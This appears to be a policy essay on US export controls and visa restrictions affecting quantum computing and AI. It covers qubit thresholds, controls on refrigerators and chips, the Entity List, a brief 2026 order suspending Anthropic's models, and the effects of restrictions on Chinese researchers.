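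Quantinuum's Helios comes closer to needing a license. It did far better than Willow in the benchmark by Proctor and colleagues, and Quantinuum reports an average two-qubit error of about 0.08%. But Helios has 98 qubits, and a machine of that size needs a license only if its error is 0.01% or lower. With two more qubits and the same accuracy, Helios would need one.

The thresholds therefore mostly concern the next generation of machines. DFN complained that officials had given no valid reason for the numbers, which also cover computers too weak for practical use. The bureau published its reasoning some weeks later, saying that a near-term generation of computers would reach these levels, which it considered sophisticated enough to raise security concerns. That explains why the rule covers machines that can't yet break a code, but not why the count starts at 34 instead of 30 or 50.

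The entry also leaves out quantum annealers, including D-Wave's. The code-breaking scare of October 2024 involved an annealer, so the new controls, introduced a month earlier, did not cover it.

### Refrigerators and other parts

For now, the controls on parts matter more than those on whole computers. Superconducting chips typically have to run at 0.02 degrees above absolute zero or colder. The wires that control and read the qubits carry heat into the refrigerator, so a larger computer needs a refrigerator that can remove heat faster. The rule covers refrigerators that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat while staying at 0.1 degrees above absolute zero for more than 48 hours.

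The bureau based that limit on the refrigerators companies already sell. It reasoned that large quantum computers tend to use more powerful refrigerators than basic research does, but conceded that the distinction is "not clear-cut". A university physicist with a large experiment may need the same model as a company building quantum computers.

The rule also covers several less obvious items:

- **Cold control chips.** Ordinary chips stop working at about −40 °C, so engineers keep them outside the refrigerator and run cables to the qubits. Chips that work within 4.5 degrees of absolute zero could sit inside, which would remove much of the cabling that limits the number of qubits.
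- **Quiet amplifiers.** A qubit gives off a very weak signal when a computer reads it. These amplifiers strengthen the signal at extremely low temperatures while adding almost no noise.
- **Cold testing machines.** These let engineers test many quantum devices on a wafer at low temperature, which greatly speeds up development.
- **Purified silicon and germanium.** In some designs, the magnetism of ordinary atomic nuclei disturbs the qubits. Makers avoid this by using isotopes whose nuclei have no spin.

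The bureau decides applications by destination. It presumes approval for a group of mostly allied countries and denial for China and other countries of concern. For everyone else, officials judge case by case whether the sale could strengthen the military of a country of concern. The bureau let foreign researchers in American laboratories keep working with the technology, subject to reporting.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), Alan Estevez, who then headed the bureau, said that coordinated controls make it "significantly more difficult" for adversaries to develop and use these technologies. The statement came out the day before the rule took effect, so it was a prediction.

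### Listed buyers and barred investors

The thresholds depend on the product being exported, but the Entity List applies to specific buyers and can block sales to them of even ordinary American instruments.

The United States put its first few Chinese quantum organizations on the Entity List in November 2021, including a national laboratory in Hefei and QuantumCTek, which makes quantum communication equipment. In May 2024 it added 22 more, among them Origin Quantum and USTC. The Wire China quotes Yin Zhangqi, a physicist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, as saying that this covered "almost all of China's core strength in quantum information research". In March 2025 the Commerce Department added seven more companies that it accused of helping China's quantum program.

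The listings reach further than the technical controls, but they cover only American goods and some foreign goods with American content or technology. A Finnish refrigerator without enough of either falls under Finnish and EU law, which is one reason Washington needed the allied lists.

The US government has also limited investment. Under an August 2023 presidential order and Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025, Americans may not invest in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers or make certain critical parts for them, including the refrigerators. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025. The Treasury rules are less strict for AI. They ban investment in a Chinese AI developer only if its system passes a threshold of computing power or serves certain purposes, such as military ones. For many other AI developers, investors only have to notify the Treasury.

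The ban probably costs Chinese quantum companies little money, because the state provides much of their capital. But American investors might also have brought customers and advice, which Chinese state funds can't easily replace. Elias Huber of Peking University told The Wire China that state funds take fewer risks and sometimes make founders personally liable for the investment.

### What China has replaced

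Guo Guangcan said in July 2024 that American blockades would speed up China's work, and his company, Origin Quantum, had already offered an example. Days after the listing that May, it announced that it could make a high-density microwave interconnect module, which carries signals in its computers, entirely in China. It had previously relied on a Japanese company for one of the parts.

Such a module takes more than a few days to develop, so Origin Quantum must have started well before the listing, perhaps because it expected restrictions or had always wanted to be self-sufficient. The listing may have affected only the timing of the announcement. The company also didn't show that its module was as good as the imported version or that it could make the module in large numbers.

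China has made progress on refrigerators too. A research center that Origin Quantum cofounded helped develop one that can cool superconducting chips. Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of MERICS told The Wire China that it was less sophisticated than those of Bluefors, the leading Finnish maker, but a breakthrough in an area that people had considered a possible chokepoint. The best comparison between the Chinese and Bluefors refrigerators would be their cooling power, which the American rule uses to set its limit, and how long they run without repairs. A refrigerator just under that limit would be enough for many experiments but could limit a much larger computer.

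The performance of finished machines is a better measure. Brian Siegelwax found high error rates on Origin Quantum's Wukong computer, but he tested it around January 2024, before the company was on the Entity List, so the controls can't explain the result. USTC's work is more informative because the university has been on the list since May 2024. Its 105-qubit chip came out within months of Google's Willow and had a similar error rate.

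In December 2025 a USTC team reported another result that Google had announced a year earlier, a logical qubit that became more reliable as it grew. Each step up in size divided the error rate by about 2.1 on Google's chip and about 1.4 on the Chinese one. If those factors held for five more steps, Google's error rate would fall about 45-fold and the Chinese one only about 5-fold. A modest difference in quality can therefore make a large difference in how many qubits a useful computer needs.

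This suggests that USTC trailed Google by about a year in one important experiment, with a real gap in quality. It doesn't show how much of the lag export controls caused. Google might have been ahead anyway, and USTC may have used equipment it bought before the restrictions. In September, Fortune (2024) reported that it was too early to tell whether American sanctions were significantly disrupting Chinese quantum research. The USTC results at least show that the listings did not quickly stop that research.

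China still needs foreign goods. According to The Wire China, no single continent has the whole supply chain for quantum computers. The dilution refrigerators that cool many of these machines run on a mixture of two forms of helium, one of them extremely rare, and China imports most of its helium. A laboratory can get by with a few domestic refrigerators and a stock of old parts, but an industry would need hundreds of refrigerators and a steady supply of spares.

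### Is it better to act early?

RAND's Parker and colleagues advised against quantum export controls in 2022, arguing that controls would hinder the international collaboration the science depended on. Huber thinks restrictions also push Chinese companies and researchers to work together on replacing foreign parts, which they might not do if they could buy better ones from abroad.

The best reply is that controls work slowly and impose little burden at this stage. A country can't take back a refrigerator or computer once a rival has it, and the rival's engineers learn from using it. Few companies make much money from selling quantum computers, and according to the table, none of the three leading machines discussed above needs a license. The bureau estimated that the whole September 2024 rule, which also covered chips and 3D printers, would add 800 submissions. At its estimate of about half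 an hour for a standard application, that is about 400 hours of paperwork.

That figure leaves out legal fees, lost sales and buyers who give up. The costs also fall unevenly, because a company like Bluefors already sells refrigerators, while the computer companies would mostly lose future sales. Still, the direct cost of the computer thresholds looks small.

Early export controls may weaken later ones. Suppose a code-breaking computer is ten years away. Controls that start now give China ten years to develop its own refrigerators, amplifiers and testing machines. If China kept buying foreign ones, it might be much more dependent on them when a ban mattered most, though it would also have learned more from the imports. Huber fears the United States would lose the leverage that this dependence would provide.

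The evidence so far supports the race reading's claim that controls can make Chinese work slower and more expensive, but nobody has shown a delay long enough to decide the outcome. Chinese companies do use the restrictions as a reason to become independent, as the hype reading holds, but many had that aim already. The strongest case is for controls on specialized parts that take years to copy and that an industry needs in large numbers. Controls on whole computers will matter more once better ones are available to sell.

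### AI chips

The United States has tried much larger controls on AI. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and many tools for making advanced chips. As with quantum computers, the chip test combined two numbers. The first was the number of operations a chip could do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits each operation used. The second was how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips. An exporter needed a license if the first number was at least 4,800 and the second was at least 600 gigabytes a second.

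Nvidia's A100 chip had a performance score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the link to 400, kept the score the same and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did much the same with a faster chip, the H100, and sold that version as the H800. Chinese companies could buy these chips legally for about a year, and DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

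In October 2023 officials dropped the link-speed condition, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a score of 2,368 but fast memory. The government then put controls on high-bandwidth memory chips in December 2024. In April 2025 it required licenses for the H20, and that summer it agreed to let sales resume. In January 2026 it loosened the controls further and began considering sales of the H200 case by case, though that chip's score of 15,832 is more than six times the H20's.

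The quantum table has the same weakness as the first chip rule. A company could sell China a very accurate computer with 99 qubits, or a larger one with an error rate just over the limit. Officials can close such a gap, as they did with chips, but buyers keep what they bought before the fix.

Chip controls seem to have limited Chinese companies' supply of chips more than the quality of their models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In June 2025 the head of the export bureau told Congress that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 that year. That is fewer than the 260,000 Nvidia chips South Korea was arranging to buy, though some outside analysts thought Huawei's number was several times higher. Yet Alibaba's Qwen models were good enough for Singapore to choose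 one over an American model.

Quantity matters far more in AI than in quantum research today. A leading AI company needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so a shortage affects it at once, while a quantum laboratory may need one refrigerator. China's success in building a few quantum machines is therefore weak evidence that it could replace banned AI chips in the numbers it needs.

### Model weights and rented chips

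In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing for chips to most of the world. Companies would also have needed a license to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

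This was the closest AI equivalent to the quantum table, a published number that developers could check in advance. The rule had little chance to work, because the next administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the rule in November 2026 and notes that it "has never been enforced". Allies had not adopted the same limits beforehand, although several had done so for quantum computers. Many allies faced caps on the number of chips they could buy, so they had little reason to object to the withdrawal.

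The November 2026 rule deals with a different gap. A Chinese company that can't import advanced chips can rent time on chips in another country and use them over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the changes, which took effect on November 19:

1. An exporter needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under US arms embargoes.
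2. Exporters also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
3. Companies that make or package chips have fewer ways to prove that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip.

Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days from that date to get a license, or they may face restrictions on future chips. The bureau exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online stores, because it considered them less dangerous.

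The government took four years to address rented chips in this way. The 2024 quantum rule covers machines, parts, software and know-how but has no similar limit on running a calculation remotely. That gap matters little while quantum computers do little useful work. It could become serious if a company rented out a quantum computer that was useful, though the company could check what customers were running and cut them off.

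The new rule also pressures countries that might prefer to stay neutral. Officials say they may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. Singapore and Malaysia can comply and lose Chinese customers, or look for chips elsewhere, as the independence reading predicts. Few suppliers could replace Nvidia soon, so most countries will probably comply for now.

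### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, and it was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

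Fable 5 was Anthropic's public model, and Mythos 5 was the more capable cybersecurity system underneath it. Anthropic shut off both for everyone, including Americans, to make sure it complied with a US order, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day.

The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted, but Reuters obtained a copy. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relayed Reuters's account. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

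Anthropic later said, more specifically, that the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, since a way around the safeguards would make the model more useful to a foreign spy service. But the two causes need different remedies, because Anthropic could repair a weak safeguard and China would still be interested in the model.

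Officials first allowed release to certain trusted partners, then lifted the controls completely on June 30. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic made three promises in exchange. It would search for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and help write standards for later models. Fable 5 returned gradually from July 1, and Anthropic said Mythos 5 was cleared for release to American organizations.

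The order probably did little to slow China's own AI developers. It lasted 18 days and took no chips, data or staff from them. It may have kept foreign spies from using two powerful models during that time, but it also kept out every hospital, bank and allied government that relied on them. Its clearest effect was on Anthropic, which made new security commitments, so the export control served as a quick way to regulate an American company.

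The letter and the quantum controls had the same legal basis but almost nothing else in common in practice. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the basis for the letter as the section on emerging technologies in the 2018 export control law. Miller & Chevalier names the same section as the mandate behind the quantum rule.

A quantum company can count its qubits and measure its errors, so it knows before it signs a contract whether it needs a license. It could comment on the American rule, and it gets easier treatment in allied countries. After the Anthropic letter, another AI company could not tell whether its next model would prompt a similar letter. Allies that had done nothing wrong lost access along with China.

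The letter's one advantage was speed. Officials took more than two years after Russia began blocking the Wassenaar list to put quantum controls in place. They could take that long because no dangerous machine was about to go on sale, whereas Fable 5 was already in use when the Amazon researchers' report reached the government.

A published threshold also suits quantum computers better than AI models. Qubit counts and error rates are fairly good signs of what a quantum computer can do, and they change slowly. A limit on training compute, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the AI Diffusion Rule, would not have caught a flaw in a model's safeguards, because bypassing the safeguards doesn't change how much compute the training used. A useful AI rule would need tests of what the model can do and how easily people can misuse it, and a way to act when someone finds a new problem after release.

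Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but argued that the law should set out a process for using it. It called the order a possible "misunderstanding", as Defense Mirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reported. A company under an order has obvious reasons to ask for such a process, but it would also help American allies, who could plan for the conditions under which they might lose access to a model, as they already can for a quantum computer.

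## Does restricting foreign researchers protect a lead?

Customs officers can stop the export of a refrigerator used in quantum computing, but a physicist who has spent years building quantum computers can take most of the know-how abroad. Governments want the best foreign scientists in their laboratories but fear that some will later take their experience to a rival. The history of Chinese quantum research provides evidence of both the benefit and the risk.

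### What Guo and Pan took home

Guo Guangcan brought little home from Toronto except his photocopied papers. According to The Wire China, he later built his first laboratory with Guo Guoping, using second-hand equipment from American universities. Many Chinese scientists still considered the field a pseudo-science, and Guo Guangcan was "lonely and helpless" for years.

Pan Jianwei, who led the Micius satellite project, learned much more abroad. He went to Austria in 1996 to work with Anton Zeilinger, a future Nobel laureate, and joined the team that first transferred the quantum state of one particle of light to another at a distance. He earned his doctorate in Vienna in 1999 and opened a laboratory in Hefei in 2001, but he did much of his research at Heidelberg, in Germany, until he moved it to China in 2008. He also encouraged his students to train in leading Western groups, and one of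 them, Lu Chao-Yang, took his doctorate at Cambridge.

Pan's European hosts also gained from this, though a security official could call it a plan to collect Western know-how. They got years of work from him, and in 2017 Zeilinger's group used Micius to hold a quantum-encrypted video call between Vienna and Beijing.

An American visa ban would not have stopped either man, since Guo Guangcan trained in Canada and Pan in Austria and Germany. Several countries would have had to turn them away before they were famous, just as several have to refuse to sell dilution refrigerators for an export ban to work. A ban today would also come late, because China now trains quantum researchers itself. Guo Guoping learned the subject from Guo Guangcan in Hefei, and in 2023 the 200 or so scientists in their company's research department had an average age of 26, so most probably trained in China.

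### How much America depends on foreigners

The best American figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *The Role of International Talent in Quantum Information Science* (2021). Officials from the National Security Agency and the Pentagon helped lead the committee that wrote it, so its case for foreign scientists can't be dismissed as university lobbying. No one keeps a full count of quantum researchers, so the committee looked at the three subjects that quantum employers most often ask for.

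| Subject | Foreign share of US doctorates, 2014–2018 | Foreign share of US postdoctoral researchers, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 43% | 63% |
| Computer and information science | 56% | 64% |
| Electrical engineering | 64% | 74% |

The committee used these shares to estimate that foreigners earned about half of the doctorates on quantum topics. It assumed that quantum students are as likely to be foreign as other students in their subjects, which may not be true.

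American universities awarded only 100 to 200 quantum doctorates a year in that period. In a year with 150, a rule that kept out 20 foreign students would reduce the country's supply of new specialists by 13%. Training a replacement often takes ten years after high school.

About 71% of foreign graduates with American doctorates in the physical sciences were still working in the United States ten years later, and across science and engineering the share was 90% for Chinese graduates. Those figures were several years old in 2021, and the National Science and Technology Council had heard that other countries were recruiting more of these people. Still, at a 90% stay rate, a ban that kept one Chinese student from going home with American training would also turn away nine who would have stayed.

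That calculation treats all ten as equally important, which they aren't in a small field. If the one who leaves is another Pan, the loss could outweigh the gain from the nine who stay, but a visa officer interviewing a 26-year-old has no way to know that.

### Prosecutions and visas

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop economic espionage. Many of its cases were about something else, usually scientists' failure to disclose Chinese jobs or income when applying for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports about 150 academic scientists under open investigation and two dozen facing criminal charges. The government arrested the best known, MIT mechanical engineer Gang Chen, in January 2021. His laboratory closed, and prosecutors dropped every charge a year later. The department ended the initiative in early 2022,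 though Xie and colleagues say it effectively continued without the name.

A presidential proclamation of May 2020, still in force a year later, works through visas instead. An officer applies it roughly as follows:

1. The officer checks whether a Chinese applicant wants a student or exchange visa for graduate study or research. Undergraduates are exempt.
2. The officer looks for past or present ties, such as study, work or funding, to an organization that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces.
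3. If there are such ties, the officer refuses the visa unless an exemption applies, for instance because the field is of no use to that policy.

According to the American Institute of Physics, the proclamation's stated reason was that advanced students could be "exploited or co-opted" by Chinese authorities to collect intellectual property. The government has not published its criteria. According to Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US*, students turned back at the border thought officers had relied on where they had studied as undergraduates. Applied this way, the rule screens people by their past rather than by what they would work on, so graduates of USTC, the center of Chinese quantum research, have good reason to worry.

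CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated that the proclamation could block more than a fifth of new Chinese graduate students in science and engineering at American universities each year, assuming officials treated every technical field as sensitive. The PIE News, citing Forbes, reported that consular officers refused 1,964 visas under the proclamation in 2021.

In 2025 the pressure spread to foreign students in general. The Association of American Universities' *Policy actions against international students* (2026) describes a State Department program that used AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The department stopped scheduling student visa interviews in May, and when it resumed them in June, it demanded to see applicants' accounts. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students'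 visas, including those of students in critical fields. Three months later the president said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

The next changes affected jobs after graduation. In September 2025 the president put a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. Since February 2026 the lottery for these visas has favored applicants with higher salaries, which helps senior engineers more than new graduates. None of these measures targeted quantum technology, but they apply to quantum physicists. The White House order of June 2026 on quantum innovation calls for new training at home and a "flow of people and ideas across like-minded countries", but it creates no visa route for the specialists the White House says the country needs.

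Britain vets the research topic as well as the person. Since 2007, most foreigners from outside a group of friendly countries have needed a certificate from the Foreign Office before starting postgraduate work in sensitive subjects, including much of physics. In 2021 the government extended the rule to visiting researchers. Applicants describe their project and funding, and need a new certificate if the project changes substantially. The process is slow, but universities know the outcome before the student arrives. According to *Moving beyond “dual use”* (Walker-Munro, 2025), the Dutch government has proposed screening every foreign-born researcher in sensitive fields, including quantum technology.

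### An exception for quantum staff

The American export rule of September 2024 could have done more damage than any of the visa measures. Had the deemed export rule applied in full, companies would probably have had to keep most Chinese employees away from listed quantum designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) says this would be "devastating to the continued progress" of the field. The bureau therefore issued a general license, a standing permission that covers everyone who meets its terms:

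- An employer may share controlled quantum software and know-how with staff from China, Russia and other countries of concern, unless a person is individually barred.
- It must report each year roughly what it would have put in a license application for them.
- It must tell the bureau within 30 days when such a person's employment ends.
- The bureau can still require a license for a particular person whose access worries it.

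The rule uses a person's latest citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats a Chinese-born physicist who has become a Canadian citizen as Canadian. The permission also covers future employees, but for an advanced type of chip transistor, the same rule covered only those Chinese staff who already had their jobs on the day it took effect.

The bureau thus controlled the machines much more tightly than the people. It also learns which Chinese citizens work on sensitive designs and when they leave. It would not have this information about a student who was refused a visa and went to Toronto instead. However, the bureau may later withdraw the permission, since it asked companies in the same document what would happen if it did.

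### China recruits, and closes its own doors

China has spent two decades trying to bring its scientists back. The Thousand Talents Program offered senior researchers abroad well-funded positions in China, and a version for younger scientists followed in 2013. American officials object more to hidden second jobs than to the salaries. The National Science and Technology Council says some programs encouraged unethical or criminal behavior, or left researchers with obligations to two employers. CNAS (2023) quotes Xi Jinping calling talent "the first resource for innovation". In October 2025, China began offering a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers.

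Foreigners who do come may not feel welcome. When an Economist correspondent arrived at Origin Quantum for a scheduled interview, the company was so alarmed that it called the police, according to The Wire China. Fewer Chinese quantum scientists now attend conferences abroad. Barry Sanders, a Canadian physicist who was a visiting professor at USTC for more than ten years, asks how much China can develop alone and how much it still gains from training elsewhere.

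### What the restrictions changed

Nobody can count the leaks that restrictions prevent, so researchers have studied careers, papers and citations instead. Their studies mostly cover science as a whole, because quantum physics is too small a field to analyze separately.

Scientists were already returning to China before the China Initiative. Xie and colleagues tracked scientists' moves using the addresses listed on 2.3 million papers. By 2018, four to five times as many junior scientists were returning each year as in 2005–2010. By 2021, the number was five to six times the 2005–2010 level, except in the life sciences. Chinese salaries and laboratories explain much of the rise, and the initiative at most sped it up.

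A survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities found that 72% did not feel safe as academics and 61% had thought about leaving the country. These percentages are probably too high, as the authors acknowledge, because frightened people had more reason to answer. Few of those who think about leaving actually go.

The evidence on students is better. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used online CVs and found that after 2016 ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programs and, if they came, 4% less likely to stay. Many chose other English-speaking countries, so not all the students the United States lost ended up in China, and its allies may have gained some of them.

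The timing suggests that the political climate mattered more than the law. The declines began two years before the China Initiative. They were larger in Republican-leaning states, and earlier research had found no rise in visa refusals that could explain them. The declines also affected researchers with Chinese surnames and Western first names, who were probably Americans. Even a narrow rule can scare away people the government never meant it to cover.

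Several studies agree that American science suffered as a result. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matches 6,926 US scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. After 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal money a year than would be expected from the second group's funding. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second. Many changed topics, as Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Changing topics protected funding in less sensitive fields but not in the most sensitive ones, where the government presumably most wanted the work to continue.

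For protecting a lead, the effect on China matters most, and the studies seem to disagree about it. Flynn and colleagues found little or no fall in output among scientists in China who had relied on American research. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans to those who had worked closely with Europeans. Those who had worked with Americans lost about 6% of their yearly citations and 9% of their papers in top journals. Both results can be right, because Chinese scientists can keep reading American papers much more easily than they can keep writing papers with Americans.

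Aghion and colleagues call the national effect "relatively modest", but they roughly estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if they had not lost collaborations. The damage was greatest for the most productive scientists and in fields that Americans dominated. Quantum computing looks like one of those fields, and these findings are the best evidence in favor of restrictions. However, they measure papers in top journals, not access to military secrets, and China's output kept rising.

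The restrictions also seem to have missed their targets. In *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026) compared the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors across subjects. It fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in physics, computer science and engineering, and by 8 to 24 points in subjects such as psychology and nursing. If security rules had driven the change, the share should have fallen more in the first group. Wagner does not claim to have measured the effect of any policy. Her totals imply that papers with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025, and that much of the decline in their share came from faster growth in purely Chinese papers.

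Those figures cover partners from every country, and work with Americans has declined more. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, finds that the United States is still China's largest research partner in critical technologies, but that their joint work began to decline in 2019.

### Guarding a laboratory without emptying it

The security case for restrictions is that foreign students can take skills home, even if they aren't spies. Much of the skill in building a quantum computer never appears in a paper, and a country can't take it back from someone who leaves. An engineer who returns home knowing how to make low-noise amplifiers could undo part of an export control on them. Walker-Munro adds that most quantum research takes place in universities, which aren't used to protecting it.

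Documented cases show the risk is real, though few public examples come from quantum research. Strider, an American intelligence company, reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, had returned to China since 1987 to work on its research programs. Such moves are usually legal. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to investigators about his part in Thousand Talents, a Chinese recruitment program. Lieber is American, so visa screening would not have applied to him.

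Supporters of openness reply that broad rules mostly affect people who pose no threat. The Carnegie Endowment argues that visa restrictions meant to stop technology transfer have unduly affected highly skilled Chinese graduates, many of whom would have stayed and contributed to American science. The Quincy Institute, which favors a restrained foreign policy, points out that joint research lets Americans see how good their rival is. This benefit grows as Chinese research improves. A Western laboratory had little to learn from USTC in Hefei in the early 1980s, but would learn a good deal from working with it today.

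On this evidence, wide restrictions are a poor way to protect a quantum lead. They deprive the United States of people it is short of, and slow China somewhat without stopping it. Checking particular projects, as Britain does, or requiring reports on particular staff, as the 2024 export rule does, loses fewer people. These narrower measures fit the race reading's advice to close off the most sensitive work, provided that the sensitive part stays small. Defense employers can't avoid the problem by hiring only native-born workers either. The Association of American Universities' *New Report Says U.S. Needs to Step Up in Global Competition* cites an analysis which found that 56% of people with science and engineering doctorates in American defense-related industries were born abroad.

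### AI researchers

The United States relies on foreigners at least as heavily in AI. About 58% of its doctorate-level computer and mathematical scientists were born abroad, according to CSIS's *Foreign-born Share of the U.S. STEM Workforce*. International students make up 71% of its full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences, according to Axios' *U.S. needs more scientists from abroad to compete with China, study says* (2023).

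China is the largest source of leading AI researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked authors at a major AI conference, found that 47% of top researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% three years earlier. Only 18% had earned theirs in the United States. American institutions still employed the largest share, 42%, but the share at Chinese institutions had risen from 11% to 28%.

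Most top Chinese researchers at American institutions have stayed. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, and a colleague tracked 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, including Song-Chun Zhu, who ran an AI center at UCLA. He announced his return in 2019 and now leads an institute at Peking University.

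Claims of an exodus therefore need checking. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. About half had been professors for seven years or less, which the paper cites as a sign that tensions had driven out more senior professors. But the group had also grown by around 10% a year, according to the same study. At that rate a group nearly doubles in seven years, so about half its members would have joined in that time even if nobody had left.

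Joint research has weakened more clearly. The number of AI papers co-written by American and Chinese researchers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew only 2.1% in 2021. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a later fall in international work on machine learning to a drop in US-Chinese papers. Companies now do much of the best research and publish less of it, which may explain some of that decline.

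China also needs foreign training less than it did when Pan was a student. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers it could trace had never left China to study or work. Keeping Chinese students out of American universities would not have stopped DeepSeek from building its models.

Beijing now worries about losing people too. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Weeks later, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. If both reports are right, China is treating AI engineers much as the United States treats people with access to classified work. These restrictions could protect secrets, but they also give ambitious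 engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to be restricted.

American AI companies do their own screening. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and others had tightened checks on staff and recruits because of Chinese espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer who had worked at Google, of stealing secrets about its AI chips and supercomputers while he was involved with companies in China. An engineer who steals a quantum design still needs refrigerators, amplifiers and a skilled team to use it, while someone who copies an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. AI companies therefore have a stronger reason than quantum companies to limit access to particular files, regardless of an employee's nationality.

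In 2024, US officials exempted quantum companies from a licensing requirement that covered only people from countries of concern. By contrast, the government's June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable was stricter and applied to all foreigners, even Anthropic's own staff. That order ended too soon to show whether foreign researchers would have left.

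## Does research become secret as it nears military use?

Keeping foreign researchers out of a laboratory achieves little if the laboratory publishes everything it learns, so a government guarding a lead may want to restrict the results as well. Under the race reading, secrecy should grow as a technology becomes useful to armies and spies, while under the hype reading it should grow wherever people become afraid. Code breaking is a good test case because it is obviously useful to spies, and researchers regularly publish estimates of how large a quantum computer it would take.

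### Open papers and a secret program

American intelligence agencies have paid for published quantum research almost from the start. Soon after Peter Shor's discovery in 1994, the National Security Agency (NSA) began funding university physicists, often through the Army Research Office. In 2016 IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started a program to build a logical qubit and gave some of the money to teams in Austria and the Netherlands. The scientists published their results. The grants let the agencies follow the whole field and judge how close it was to a code-breaking machine.

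The NSA also worked on quantum computing in secret. In January 2014 the Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency wanted to build a "cryptologically useful" quantum computer. The effort was part of a $79.7 million research program called Penetrating Hard Targets, and much of the work on the computer took place under classified contracts at a laboratory in Maryland.

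The NSA program's technical goals were modest. One was to gain full control of two qubits in a semiconductor, which university laboratories were also attempting. The documents described the NSA as roughly level with laboratories sponsored by the European Union and the Swiss government. Outsiders rarely get to compare a secret quantum program with public research, and this comparison covers only one agency more than a decade ago. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a secret program must be far ahead.

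### Why the estimates fell

A published estimate from 2012 put the machine needed to break RSA-2048 at about a billion physical qubits. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate to 20 million qubits running for eight hours. Schneier, in *Factoring 2048-bit Numbers Using 20 Million Qubits*, called this interesting but did not want to overstate the risk, because the largest machines then had 50 to 100 qubits. Gidney and Ekerå's paper appeared openly even though Ekerå worked for the Swedish armed forces.

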